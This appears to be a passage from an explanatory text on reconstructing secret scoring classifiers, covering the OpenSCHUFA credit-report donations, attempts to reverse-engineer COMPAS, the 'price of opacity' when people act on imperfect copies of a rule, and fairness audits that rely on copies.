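In early 2018 two non-profit organisations, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, launched OpenSCHUFA, the data-donation project mentioned earlier. German banks, phone companies and landlords consult SCHUFA's credit scores. The organisers helped people request their credit reports and asked them to upload the reports. By November, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018), people had sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests, but only about 3,000 had donated their reports. CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) explains part of the gap. The reports came by post, so people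 had to photograph them before uploading. The organisers had also chosen not to collect email addresses, so they couldn't send reminders.

Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the donations. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* gives their number as roughly 2,000, while Elmer's *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, Der Spiegel's own account, gives it as about 2,800. The journalists found that older people, women and people who seldom moved house tended to get better scores. Some people got poor scores although SCHUFA had no record of unpaid debts. SCHUFA held three or fewer pieces of data on almost a quarter of the donors.

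The journalists also found that the rule had changed, and the change was more complicated than the lender's. SCHUFA had introduced four versions of its score since 1997, and its clients were still using old versions alongside new ones. In one case the scores from versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10%. The donated reports listed scores from several versions, so the journalists could compare them directly.

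They did not find the formula, as the trade journal Kreditwesen (2018) pointed out. The Open Knowledge Foundation said it couldn't tell exactly how each factor affected the score, or whether SCHUFA used the factors separately or in combination. The organisers knew their sample wasn't representative and had planned to correct it by appealing to particular groups. But when the European data protection regulation, the GDPR, came into force in May 2018, SCHUFA began to send people much less information, so later donations were useless to the project.

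A master's thesis summarised by waackph in *MA Social bias in scoring* analysed the same data with a linear regression, which gives each feature a single weight, and a Gaussian process, which can follow curved relationships. Both models linked greater age to better scores, but from version 2 to version 3 of the score for banks, the weight of age fell in the linear regression and rose in the Gaussian process. Women had a small advantage in the older versions that almost vanished in version 3, so an analysis that mixed the versions could have overstated women's advantage in the newest one. The thesis found no strong evidence that living in eastern Germany affected the score.

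This is about as much as donated records can usually support. The finding on age is credible because two methods agree on the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on the model. The models may also have had the wrong form. SCHUFA says it currently uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. If it already used boosted trees in 2018, a linear regression could only have approximated them.

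SCHUFA has since published much more. In October 2022 it released a simulator that estimated people's scores in seven steps, but it kept the formula secret to prevent manipulation (Basic Thinking, 2022). In March 2026 it introduced a new score that people can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). The new score, which runs from 100 to 999, is the sum of points for twelve criteria, so outsiders no longer need to reconstruct it. SCHUFA says that neither age nor sex is among the criteria (Biallo, 2026). This doesn't contradict the findings of 2018, which concerned older scores. A score that leaves out age could also still favour older people if it rewarded, say, having had the same bank account for many years.

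A bigger sample might help test whether credit scores are accurate, which doesn't require a copy of the rule. According to noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries*, the privacy organisation has gathered more than 28,000 scores from another credit agency, CRIF, and plans to compare them with the finances of the people concerned.

### The COMPAS score

COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and argued that the system was biased against black defendants. Part of its evidence was a regression in which black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with the same age, sex and criminal history.

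In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the same records. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score was a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence. The researchers had most of the criminal-history items behind the subscales but none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use, which defendants mostly supply in a questionnaire.

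Their method avoids some of the problems that missing features usually cause. According to the documentation, only the two age terms can lower the score, so the lowest-scoring defendants aged 30 should be people with a single arrest and nothing else to raise their scores. Their scores show what the formula gives for being 30. Repeating this for every age traces the lower edge of a plot of scores against age, which the researchers can see without knowing anyone's questionnaire answers. They have to assume that such a low-risk person exists at most ages, and they could check this only for the subscales they had data on.

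The lower edge was bent, although the documentation implies a straight line. Each extra year of age lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

This matters for ProPublica's regression, which assumed a straight line. A straight line fitted to a curve like this one gives the youngest defendants too few points. Black defendants in the Broward records were more often young, so the regression could attribute the missing points to race, as an outsider could attribute the lender's concern with debt to age. Rudin and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's large effect of race. They then subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained models to predict the rest, with and without race:

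| Model | Typical error without race | Typical error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Race hardly improved the predictions, so they concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

The evidence for the bent curve is stronger than the evidence about race. Race slightly improved every model, but the researchers expected the missing items on work and drug use to be strongly correlated with it. Their models also predicted the rest of the score poorly, even from criminal history, so much of the formula remained unexplained. They call their account of the formula a hypothesis that only Northpointe could check. They did show that ProPublica's regression doesn't prove its conclusion, because models with and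 without race fit the scores almost equally well. Fisher and colleagues, whose work they cite, started from this ambiguity. They searched all the models that closely approximate COMPAS for the ones that depend most and least on race, which gives a range for that dependence instead of a single estimate.

ProPublica also found that COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes for black and white defendants. It compared scores with later arrests, which does not require reconstructing the model. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model using only age would be just as unfair by this measure. Northpointe also rejected ProPublica's claims, using a different definition of fairness.

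The COMPAS forests that Khouna and colleagues recovered were the researchers' own models, so their success says nothing about Northpointe's formula.

### Groups that learn from their own members

When people learn a rule from their friends, different groups of friends can learn different things. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model an owner who gives everyone a linear score with secret weights. The model works in four steps:

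1. The owner chooses the weights that will produce the largest total improvement in people's true quality, such as their ability to repay.
2. The first members of each group apply without knowing the weights and receive their scores.
3. Later members see the features and scores of earlier members of their own group and estimate the weights from them. Where several sets of weights fit equally well, they choose the smallest.
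4. They change their features to raise their estimated score, balancing the gain against the cost of each change.

The third step means that a group learns the correct weights for features that vary among its members and treats the others as irrelevant. Suppose true quality is 2 × rating − debt, with both features measured from their average, and the owner scores people by the same formula. Members of group A differ only in their ratings, and members of group B only in their debts. Group A learns the rating's weight of 2 and ignores debt, while group B learns debt's weight of −1 and ignores the rating. In the model, the effort a change takes rises with the square of its size, so people change a feature in proportion to its estimated weight. If group A raises its rating by 2 units, group B lowers its debt by 1, so group A's quality rises by 4 and group B's by 1. This happens even though both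 groups face the same rule and need the same effort for the same change.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that if changing features takes both groups the same effort, the gap in their improvement can't exceed the distance between what the two groups would learn if the owner used the true weights. They also show that a group can become worse off. In one example, only the second of two features affects quality. The first group's members have only ever seen the two features move in opposite directions, so the owner can motivate them more strongly by also penalising the first feature. In the second group, only the first feature varies. Its members learn that less of it is better, but the easiest way for them to reduce it also lowers the second feature. If the true weight of the second feature is 1, the first group's quality rises by 2.11, compared with 1.5 if the owner had used the true weights.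 The second group's quality falls by 0.16, whereas under the true weights it would have stayed the same.

Unequal information isn't enough to cause this kind of harm. Nobody becomes worse off if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, or if the groups learn about entirely separate features. In either case, unequal information can still make one group improve much more than the other.

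The researchers also ran simulations on two public datasets, one of credit card customers in Taiwan and the Adult income data. They split people by characteristics that often shape friendships, and assumed equal costs. No group became worse off, but the gaps in improvement between groups varied widely. On the model's scale, the gap was 0.05 between more and less educated Taiwanese customers, and 0.34 between those aged 25 or under and those who were older. In the Adult data, it was 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else.

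These figures show what would happen if people behaved as the model assumes, since the researchers didn't observe who people's friends were or how people responded to their scores. The model also assumes that the rule is linear and that friends share their exact scores. Friends who shared only whether the lender had accepted them would learn less, and probably more slowly. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, replace the friends with a noisy signal of the rule and study groups that differ in how hard it is for them to change. They find that the gap between groups doesn't always shrink as the signal gets clearer, and is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

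### Copying people who were accepted

An applicant can also copy someone the rule accepted instead of estimating the rule. The friends' decisions in the first section showed only that the threshold lies between 0.52 and 0.66. An applicant at 0.5 who raises her rating to the midpoint, 0.59, is rejected, because the threshold is actually 0.60. If she matches the friend at 0.66 instead, she raises her rating by 0.06 more than she needed to but gets the loan.

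Imitating an accepted friend is only this safe if the applicant copies every feature that affects the decision. The two-feature lender accepts a friend with a rating of 0.55 and a debt of 0.5, but an applicant with the same rating and a debt of 0.8 fails by a wide margin.

Several models of strategic behaviour include imitation. Heidari and colleagues, whom Bechavod and colleagues cite, modelled people who imitate a role model from their own group, and studied how much effort different groups made. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), each person sees some of the people who received a positive decision and picks the one who offers the best return after costs. She needs to come only within a certain distance of that person, because the owner must treat similar people alike. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) drops the assumption that imitators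 know what they will end up with. A fraudulent borrower who buys a stolen identity doesn't know whose credit history it will be. An honest borrower who adopts the habits of reliable ones can't be sure how far her record will improve.

### What a copy can tell one person

A copy made from observed decisions can describe a population well and still be of little use to someone near the boundary. If ratings and debts are unrelated, the outsider who sees ratings but not debts can learn from enough random records that each extra 0.01 of rating between 0.25 and 0.75 raises the chance of acceptance by two percentage points. The outsider can also predict the decision with certainty for the half of applicants outside that range. But for an applicant rated 0.5, the outsider can only predict a 50% chance of acceptance, and more records of the same kind won't improve that prediction.

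Rudin and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked at individual defendants. Some people with long criminal records had the lowest possible COMPAS score. Unseen risk factors could explain a score that looks too high but, according to the documentation, not one that looks too low, so the researchers suspected data entry errors. They couldn't confirm this for any of the defendants they listed. In another case, a prisoner who had been refused parole found a mistake in his COMPAS form but couldn't show that it had affected his score, because he didn't know the formula.

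In Germany, people in this position have a legal route that doesn't depend on a copy of the classifier. According to the consumer federation vzbv (2026), a 2023 ruling of the European Court of Justice treats a score as an automated decision when it largely determines whether someone gets a contract. The applicant can then demand human review and contest the decision.

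## Why can a small error in the copy become a large error for those who act on it?

A copy that very rarely disagrees with the original classifier can still harm the people who act on it. They use the copy to decide what to change, and the easiest change that seems to work takes them exactly to the copy's decision boundary, where the copy is most likely to be wrong.

### A 0.5% error that costs 20% of applicants their loans

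Take the lender with one rating, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a threshold of 0.6. Suppose the applicants who would repay are those rated 0.4 or higher. Applicants can raise their rating by up to 0.2 before applying, for example by opening more credit cards, which doesn't make them more able to repay. The lender expects this, so it has set its threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.4. If everyone knows the threshold, the lender makes no mistakes, because applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 raise their ratings to 0.6 and get loans, while those below 0.4 can't reach 0.6.

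Now suppose everyone believes the threshold is 0.595. Applicants between 0.395 and 0.595 raise their ratings to 0.595 and stop there, because they think further effort would be wasted. Those between 0.595 and 0.6 think they are safe and do nothing. The lender rejects both groups.

If everyone believes the threshold is 0.605 instead, applicants from 0.405 upwards reach 0.605 and get loans. Only those between 0.4 and 0.405 lose out, because they wrongly think they can't reach the threshold.

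| Threshold people believe in | Copy's disagreement rate | Creditworthy people rejected | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.595 | 0.5% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.600 | 0% | None | 0% |
| 0.605 | 0.5% | 0.4 to 0.405 | 0.5% |

The two wrong beliefs are equally far from the truth, but one does 40 times as much damage as the other. Making the low estimate more accurate doesn't help. If people believe the cutoff is 0.5999, they stop there, and the lender still rejects everyone between 0.4 and 0.6.

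### Better estimates and safer ones

Suppose people estimate the threshold from n random decisions by taking the midpoint between the highest rejected rating and the lowest accepted one. The average error is about 1/(2n), but the estimate is too low about half the time, and then 20% of applicants lose their loans however small the error is. The expected loss is therefore about 10% of applicants, plus a little for the times when the estimate is too high. It is 10.25% with 100 decisions and still 10% with a million. The expected loss is the same if each applicant learns from her own friends, because about half of the people rated between 0.4 and 0.6 will then have an estimate that is too low.

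Applicants could avoid this by matching the lowest rating they have seen the lender accept, as the applicant who copied her friend at 0.66 did. On average, that rating is only about 1/n above the threshold. With 100 decisions, people would aim for about 0.61. Only applicants between 0.4 and 0.41, or 1% of the total, would lose, and with a million decisions almost nobody would. But everyone who moves would raise her rating by about 0.01 more than necessary, and people already between 0.6 and 0.61 would make an unnecessary effort.

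The midpoint is the better estimate for keeping the disagreement rate low, because its average error is half as large, but the lowest accepted rating is much better for someone who has to act on the estimate.

### Caution with several features

Being cautious is harder when the rule has several features, because there is no single lowest accepted rating to aim for. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) works out what a cautious person would do. In its model, the owner announces a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one, and each person changes her features only if a point that every classifier in the set would accept is within her reach. The same reasoning applies to an outsider who has used past decisions to narrow the rule down to a set of candidates.

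An outsider who knows the weights and is unsure only about the constant can be cautious in the same way as with one feature. The two-feature lender accepts applicants when 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 is at least zero, where x₁ is the rating and x₂ the debt. If the constant could be anything from −0.6 to −0.4, a cautious applicant uses −0.6, which shifts the line slightly without changing its direction.

Uncertain weights are more of a problem. Suppose the applicant knows the constant, −0.5, but knows only that the rating's weight is between 1.8 and 2.2 and the debt's weight is between −1.2 and −0.8. She has a rating of 0.3 and a debt of 0.4. Under the lender's actual rule, she needs to raise her rating to 0.45. To be certain of the loan, she must allow for weights of 1.8 and −1.2, so she needs a rating of 0.544. If she can raise her rating by at most 0.2, she will give up, although an increase of 0.15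 would have been enough.

The safety margin grows with the number of features. If each of ten weights is uncertain by 0.2 in either direction, and the features have an average size of 0.5, the worst case lowers the applicant's total by 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. With d uncertain weights there are 2^d extreme combinations, which is over a thousand for ten features. Hikri and Rosenfeld give a method that usually finds the safe point requiring the least effort from the applicant after checking only about d of these combinations, so the main obstacle is that effort rather than the calculation.

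Sometimes no safe point exists. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that, when the constant is negative, a safe point exists only if the applicant is sure of the sign of at least one weight. Otherwise, as far as the applicant knows, all the weights could be zero, and such a rule would reject everybody. An applicant who has seen only a few friends' decisions may not be sure of any weight's sign.

### The enlargement set

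The study of hidden loan rules by Ghalme and colleagues generalizes the lender's problem. In their model, the owner trains a classifier f to withstand gaming, just as the lender deliberately set its threshold 0.2 too high. The owner keeps f secret but expects people to respond as if they knew it. Instead, each person trains a copy f̂ on decisions she has seen and responds to the copy. A person gains 1 from acceptance and loses 1 from rejection, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. She therefore makes the lowest-cost change that f̂ would accept, if it costs less than 2.

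The enlargement set contains everyone who would receive a different final decision if they responded to f̂ instead of f. When people believe the threshold is 0.595, this set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, while f and f̂ disagree only between 0.595 and 0.6.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that there are only two ways to be in the enlargement set:

- The copy leads a person to a point that it accepts and the real classifier rejects, though she could have reached a point that the real classifier accepts. This happens to everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 who believes 0.595.
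- The real classifier would accept a change that she could afford, but the copy would reject it and offers no affordable alternative, so she does nothing. This happens to the people between 0.4 and 0.405 who believe 0.605.

Everyone in the enlargement set would get a loan if the owner published the rule, but is refused one when the rule is secret. Errors in the copy never have the opposite effect of getting someone a loan she couldn't have got under the published rule. If the real classifier accepts a person who acted on the copy, she reached an accepted point through changes she could manage. Had she known the real rule, she could have made the same changes or easier ones.

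### The price of opacity

The price of opacity is the owner's error rate when people respond to the copy, minus its error rate when they respond to the published classifier. Creditworthy people in the enlargement set raise it, because the owner wrongly rejects applicants it would have accepted had the classifier been published. People in the set who wouldn't have repaid lower it, because the owner is right to reject them.

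Suppose again that everyone believes 0.595, but that people become creditworthy at a different rating from the one the lender had in mind:

| Creditworthy from | Error if published | Error if secret | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 0.55 | 15% | 5% | −10 points |

The enlargement set is the same 20% of applicants in each row. In the last row, the lender's threshold is much too low for its applicants, and secrecy happens to correct this by keeping most of them out.

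Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive whenever the enlargement set contains a larger share of people than twice the owner's error with a published classifier. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let G be the share of people in the enlargement set who are creditworthy and B the share who are not. The size of the set is G + B, and the price is G − B.
2. The price is therefore the size of the set minus 2B.
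3. The owner wrongly accepts every person counted in B when it publishes the classifier, so B is at most the published error rate. The price is then at least the size of the set minus twice that rate.

In the first row of the table, the set holds 20% and twice the published error is zero, so the price must be positive. In the second row the two figures are equal, and in the third the set is smaller, so the theorem does not guarantee a positive price in either. Ghalme and colleagues also describe cases where the price is positive only if the condition holds, so nobody could prove a weaker condition without further assumptions about who is creditworthy.

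Secrecy can therefore do more harm to an owner with a better classifier. An owner who trains on more data makes fewer errors when it publishes the classifier, so a smaller enlargement set is enough for secrecy to increase its error.

The theorem assumes the owner doesn't know what people believe. If the lender knew everyone believed the threshold was 0.595, it could lower its threshold to 0.595 and reject almost nobody by mistake. Ghalme and colleagues show that an owner who knows how people's beliefs depend on its classifier can learn a good one from examples, with a guarantee like those for ordinary learning. But the owner can seldom know this, because it keeps its classifier secret.

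### Simulated borrowers

Ghalme and colleagues tested how large the price of opacity might be on artificial data and on real loan records. In the artificial experiment, each person had one feature, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. People above zero were qualified, and anyone could raise her feature by up to 2. The owner learned a threshold from 4,000 examples, so it should be close to 2. Each of 1,000 other people then trained a copy on her own random set of between 4 and 4,096 decisions.

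When people saw very few decisions, the price of opacity was about 0.5, meaning that secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the owner's error rate. It fell as people saw more decisions, but levelled off near 0.3 at about 100 decisions, even though the copies' disagreement rate had become negligible at around 30.

The arithmetic from the lender example roughly accounts for these numbers. About 48% of people lie between 0 and 2, and nearly all of them lose out if their copies put the threshold slightly too low. If copies put it too low exactly half the time, the price of opacity would be about 0.24, so 0.3 suggests that they did so somewhat more often. In the setting that Ghalme and colleagues analyse, it can't exceed 0.5, because half of the people are unqualified and a copy's errors can add to it only through qualified people. They write that it can come arbitrarily close to 1 if people's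 features are bunched tightly enough, but that can't happen when half of the people are unqualified. It could approach 1 if almost everyone were qualified and just below the threshold. If all the lender's applicants had ratings between 0.4 and 0.6, the 0.595 copy would be wrong about 2.5% of them, and the lender would reject every applicant.

An appendix repeats the experiment with more features, choosing the number of decisions so that copies were wrong on at most 1% of people. With one feature, the price was about 0.35 in roughly half of the runs and zero in the rest, which is consistent with the result depending on the direction of the error. With two features, it rose sharply and almost never dropped to zero. It then declined slowly but was still large with 150 features. The design may partly explain the jump, because only changes to the first feature cost anything, so a copy that gives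 even a tiny weight to another feature makes acceptance look free. In another appendix, where the population was a mixture of two bell curves, the price was negative throughout.

The loan records came from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests with six features, including available credit, the amount requested and the length of the credit history. They counted a request as good if Prosper had graded it B or better. Each simulated borrower trained a copy of the classifier on a random sample of its decisions. With few examples, secrecy raised the owner's error by about 9 percentage points, and the classifier did no better than if nobody had changed anything. With 4,096 examples, the increase was still about 4 points. Plots of the simulated borrowers' changes suggest why. With 128 examples, some borrowers changed their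 features in the wrong direction. With 1,024, most changed them in the right direction, but many stopped just short of the boundary.

Borrowers who had only a few decisions to learn from did much worse than the rest. The owner rejected roughly half of the good borrowers in this group whom it would have accepted under a published rule. In practice, borrowers with few examples would be people who didn't have many friends who had applied for loans.

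Prosper used to run a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could also give borrowers the decisions of their real friends and friends of friends. They describe five borrowers:

| Borrower | What she had seen | What she did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many friends, accepted and rejected | Nothing, correctly | Accepted |
| B | Mostly rejected friends | Changed when she didn't need to | Accepted |
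| C | All friends rejected but one | Changed when she didn't need to | Rejected |
| D | Some accepted friends | Changed, but not enough | Rejected |
| E | Few friends | Nothing, thinking a change too costly | Rejected |

C's case could not arise with the one-feature lender, where a higher rating never hurts an applicant. With six features, a copy can lead applicants to change their features in the wrong direction, and someone who would have got the loan can lose it by following the copy. The price of opacity counts only wrong decisions, so it leaves out B's wasted effort.

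Ghalme and colleagues also tested a safety margin. Borrowers made the change the copy recommended, then went further in the same direction, spending an extra 1% or 10% of the most they would ever spend. This narrowed the gap only when the copy was already good, and closing it took about 1,000 examples and the larger margin. Going further helps someone like D, who was heading the right way, but not someone like C.

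These experiments simulated borrowers who trusted their copies completely and made the easiest change that the copies accepted. Real applicants probably overshoot a little, and many would not respond at all, which would make the effect smaller. The records also cover only loans that attracted enough funding, and good borrowers were identified by Prosper's own grade, not by whether they repaid. The experiments are good evidence that accurate copies don't remove the price of opacity, but weaker evidence about its size at a real lender. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) extends the comparison to owners who update their classifier as people respond.

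### A limit on how far an error can grow

The error rate after people act depends on how much their actions change the mix of inputs. Suppose the copy and the classifier disagree on a fraction ε of people before anyone acts, and that acting multiplies the share of people in any set of inputs by at most ρ. A set that contains 1% of people beforehand then contains at most ρ% afterwards. The inputs on which the copy and the classifier disagree are one such set, so after people have acted, the two disagree on at most a fraction ρε of them.

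In the first section, the 0.58 copy's disagreement rate rose from 2% to 10% when half of applicants had ratings between 0.55 and 0.65. Ratings in that range had become five times as common, so ρ was 5.

No fixed ρ holds when applicants respond to a copy. If everyone believes the cutoff is 0.595, the disagreement region contains 0.5% of applicants before they respond and 20.5% afterwards, which is 41 times as many. If everyone believes it is 0.5999, the region contains 0.01% before and 20.01% afterwards, about 2,000 times as many. A more accurate copy has a smaller ε but a ρ that is larger in nearly the same proportion, so their product stays near 20%.

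The bound becomes useful again if people can't control their features exactly. Suppose that applicants are equally likely to end up anywhere within 0.02 of the rating they aim for. The 20% of people who aim for 0.595 are then spread over a range of 0.04, where they add five times the original weight to each rating. Including the people who were already there, ρ is 6. The copy is wrong about 3% of applicants after they have moved, instead of 20.5%, and a copy with a threshold of 0.5999 would be wrong about only 0.06%. Half of the people who aim for exactly 0.6 now fall short of it, but more accurate copies lead to fewer mistakes, which they didn't when everyone could stop exactly on the boundary.

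The same reasoning applies whenever someone uses a copy on inputs other than those used to measure its disagreement rate. The rate in the new use depends on how much more common that use makes the inputs the copy gets wrong.

### Advice based on a copy

An adviser or a website might use a copy to recommend the smallest change that would get an applicant a loan. Each recommendation would move the applicant only as far as the copy's boundary, so the copy's fidelity over the whole population is a poor guide to how often the advice works. The 0.595 copy has 99.5% fidelity, but all of the recommendations based on it fail.

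With two features, the same copy can give good advice to some people and bad advice to others. The outsider in an earlier example copied the two-feature lender from three scores that the lender had rounded to one decimal place. The copy's weights were about (1.79, −0.98), its constant was −0.41, and it disagreed with the lender on 1.2% of applicants. Someone with a rating of 0 and a debt of 1 who relied on the copy would aim for a rating of 0.60 and a debt of 0.67, the closest point the copy accepts, and the lender would accept her. Someone with a rating of 0.3 and a debt of 0.4 would aim for a rating of 0.41 and a debt of 0.34, and the lender would narrowly reject her.

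The copy's line and the lender's line cross where rating and debt are both 0.5. The copy is too lenient at lower debts and too strict at higher ones. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, exactly half of those the copy rejects receive advice that fails. Adding 0.024 to the recommended rating would have made the advice work for all of them.

Some ways of training a copy push its errors in one direction, which makes the problem worse. Copies trained on a lender's explanations of its rejections tend to place the boundary too low, so advice based on them fails consistently instead of half the time. An adviser should therefore test the recommended points directly, by looking for past applicants close to them or submitting a few as queries, because checking the copy on a random sample of applicants won't reveal the problem.

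### Altered inputs tested on a copy

Engineers testing how easily small changes can mislead an image classifier sometimes have only a copy to work with. They alter pictures until the copy misclassifies them, then check whether the original makes the same mistakes. Altering a picture this way resembles an applicant's response to a classifier, because both push an input across a decision boundary.

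In the 2019 clothing experiment, the copy and the original disagreed on 6.6% of ordinary pictures and 32.9% of pictures altered to mislead the original, so ρ must have been at least about 5. If pictures altered to mislead a copy fail to mislead the original, the copy may be inaccurate near the boundary, so the test doesn't show that the original is robust.

Jagielski and colleagues got a very different result from copies whose weights they had largely recovered. They altered pictures of handwritten digits to mislead these copies, and every picture that misled a copy also misled the original. This was true even for the largest network, with 400,000 parameters, whose copy had only 99.31% fidelity on ordinary pictures. One reason is that the copies' boundaries were close to the originals'. Another may be that the method keeps changing a picture for 20 steps within a fixed limit, even after the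 picture crosses the copy's boundary, which leaves room for error in the copy.

### Audits based on a copy

An auditor who examines one group at a time changes the mix of inputs, even though no one's features change. If a group makes up 5% of the population, looking only at its members multiplies their weight by 20. A copy that disagrees with the classifier on 1% of all people can therefore disagree on up to 20% of the group, if all the errors fall there. The group's measured acceptance rate can then be wrong by as much as 20 percentage points.

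A small error in the copy can hide serious discrimination. One copy matched 98% of a lender's decisions but didn't show that the lender rejected a whole district. Suppose an owner accepts 20% of people in one group and 40% of everyone else. The group's acceptance rate is half the others' rate, well short of the four-fifths rule, an American employment guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. The copy could still show 40% for both.

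*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) gives the accuracy a copy needs for an auditor to estimate the gap between two groups' acceptance rates to within a given tolerance. If the smaller group makes up a share p of the population, the copy's disagreement rate must be at most p times the tolerance. For a group of 5% and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is 0.05%, or one person in 2,000. This rule is a guarantee for the worst case, and a copy whose errors are spread evenly over both groups would estimate the gap much more accurately. But an auditor can't assume an even spread, because the usual ways of training a copy ignore group membership and may therefore leave it less accurate for some groups than for others (Ajarra and Basu, 2026, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*).

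An auditor can guard against this by reporting the results of all the copies that fit the evidence instead of choosing one. The friends' decisions in the first section showed that the lender's threshold is above 0.52 and no higher than 0.66, so the acceptance rate over the whole population must be between 34% and 48%. For a group whose ratings are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. A copy with the midpoint threshold of 0.59 would give 55% for the group, with no indication of how wide that range is.

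Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use this approach to audit language models that score text. They measure how well the model ranks harmful comments above harmless ones, and compare this ability between comments about different groups. Their method works in rounds:

1. Query the model on some comments and record its scores.
2. Train two copies that both reproduce these scores closely, one making the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other making it as small as possible.
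3. Stop if the two gaps are close enough, and report the value halfway between them.
4. Otherwise, query the comments on which the two copies disagree most, and repeat.

On a hate-speech classifier to which the researchers had deliberately added a bias, the method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while sampling evenly from each group needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model that they asked to judge people's occupations from short biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The method needs so few queries because neither copy has to imitate the model reliably. Hartmann and colleagues found that a single copy did so only after about 500 to 750 queries.

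However, their range depends on the family of copies, which are versions of BERT, a much smaller language model than GPT-4.1-mini. If no version of BERT can behave as GPT-4.1-mini does, the true gap could lie outside the range. The range could also be too narrow if training fails to find the most extreme copies.

An auditor who only needs a group's acceptance rate does not need a copy of the classifier. About 400 random decisions from the group give the rate to within 5 percentage points, and about 10,000 give it to within one point, whatever kind of classifier the owner uses. But Yan and Zhang note that after the audit, the owner could switch to a classifier that gives the same answers on the sampled cases and different answers elsewhere. If the family of classifiers is flexible enough, this could change the gap in acceptance rates between groups by up to 50 points. An auditor who considers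 every classifier that fits the answers is protected against this, because the new classifier is among them.

An owner who gives false answers during an audit can mislead the auditor. Ajarra and Basu simulated such an owner with a linear classifier trained on the COMPAS data. When the owner was honest, an auditor who eliminated every candidate that contradicted an answer recovered the classifier exactly. When the owner falsified some answers to hide a bias, the auditor's error rose to 0.074, since a single false answer is enough to eliminate the true classifier. A method that compared members of different groups directly, and took a majority vote over similar cases, had an error of 0.019 with honest answers and 0.021 with false ones. These are averages over five runs on a small problem, so they are better evidence of how the two approaches fail than of how large the errors would be in a real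 audit.

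## Is a decision-maker better off hiding the classifier or publishing it?

A lender can do worse when applicants act on a good guess at its secret threshold than when they know the threshold. Secrecy can also leave the owner better off (a negative "price of opacity"). The argument for secrecy is that applicants can't aim at a rule they don't know, but they aim at a guess instead, and the owner can't predict the guess. Whether to publish therefore depends largely on what applicants believe when the rule is secret, and researchers have modelled those beliefs in several ways.

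### The owner moves first

All of these models start from strategic classification as Hardt and colleagues defined it. They treat it as a game with two moves:

1. The owner, who knows how much it costs people to change their features, publishes a classifier.
2. Each person sees the classifier and changes her features if acceptance is worth more to her than the change costs.

The classifier's owner wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything to get a better result. In one of the researchers' examples, a school looks at how many books a family owns, since this predicts how well children do in class. Parents who know this can collect books that no one reads.

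Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and every family would buy up to 50 more to secure a place. If the school sets the threshold at 100, families with as few as 50 will buy enough to get in. If it sets the threshold at 150, only families that already have at least 100 will get in, so the school admits the children it wanted. However, families with 100 to 149 books have to buy more just to qualify.

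Hardt and colleagues prove that an owner can learn such a rule efficiently when the cost of a change is the difference between the costs of two states, as it is with books. For costs in general, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the researchers had estimated the spammers' costs badly.

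### When hiding the rule helps the owner

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what an owner loses by publishing its classifier. They define the price of transparency as the owner's cost with a published classifier divided by the cost with a hidden one, assuming that people cannot game a hidden classifier.

The lender's published threshold of 0.6 caused no such loss, because everyone could raise their rating by the same 0.2. Suppose only half of the applicants can do so, and that the creditworthy are again those rated 0.4 or higher. With a published threshold of 0.4, the lender wrongly accepts the half of those rated between 0.2 and 0.4 who can raise their ratings, which is 10% of all applicants. With a threshold of 0.6, it wrongly rejects the half of those rated between 0.4 and 0.6 who can't, which is also 10%. Any threshold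 in between leads to some mistakes of each kind, and they still add up to 10%. If the lender hides a threshold of 0.4 and nobody raises their rating, it makes no mistakes.

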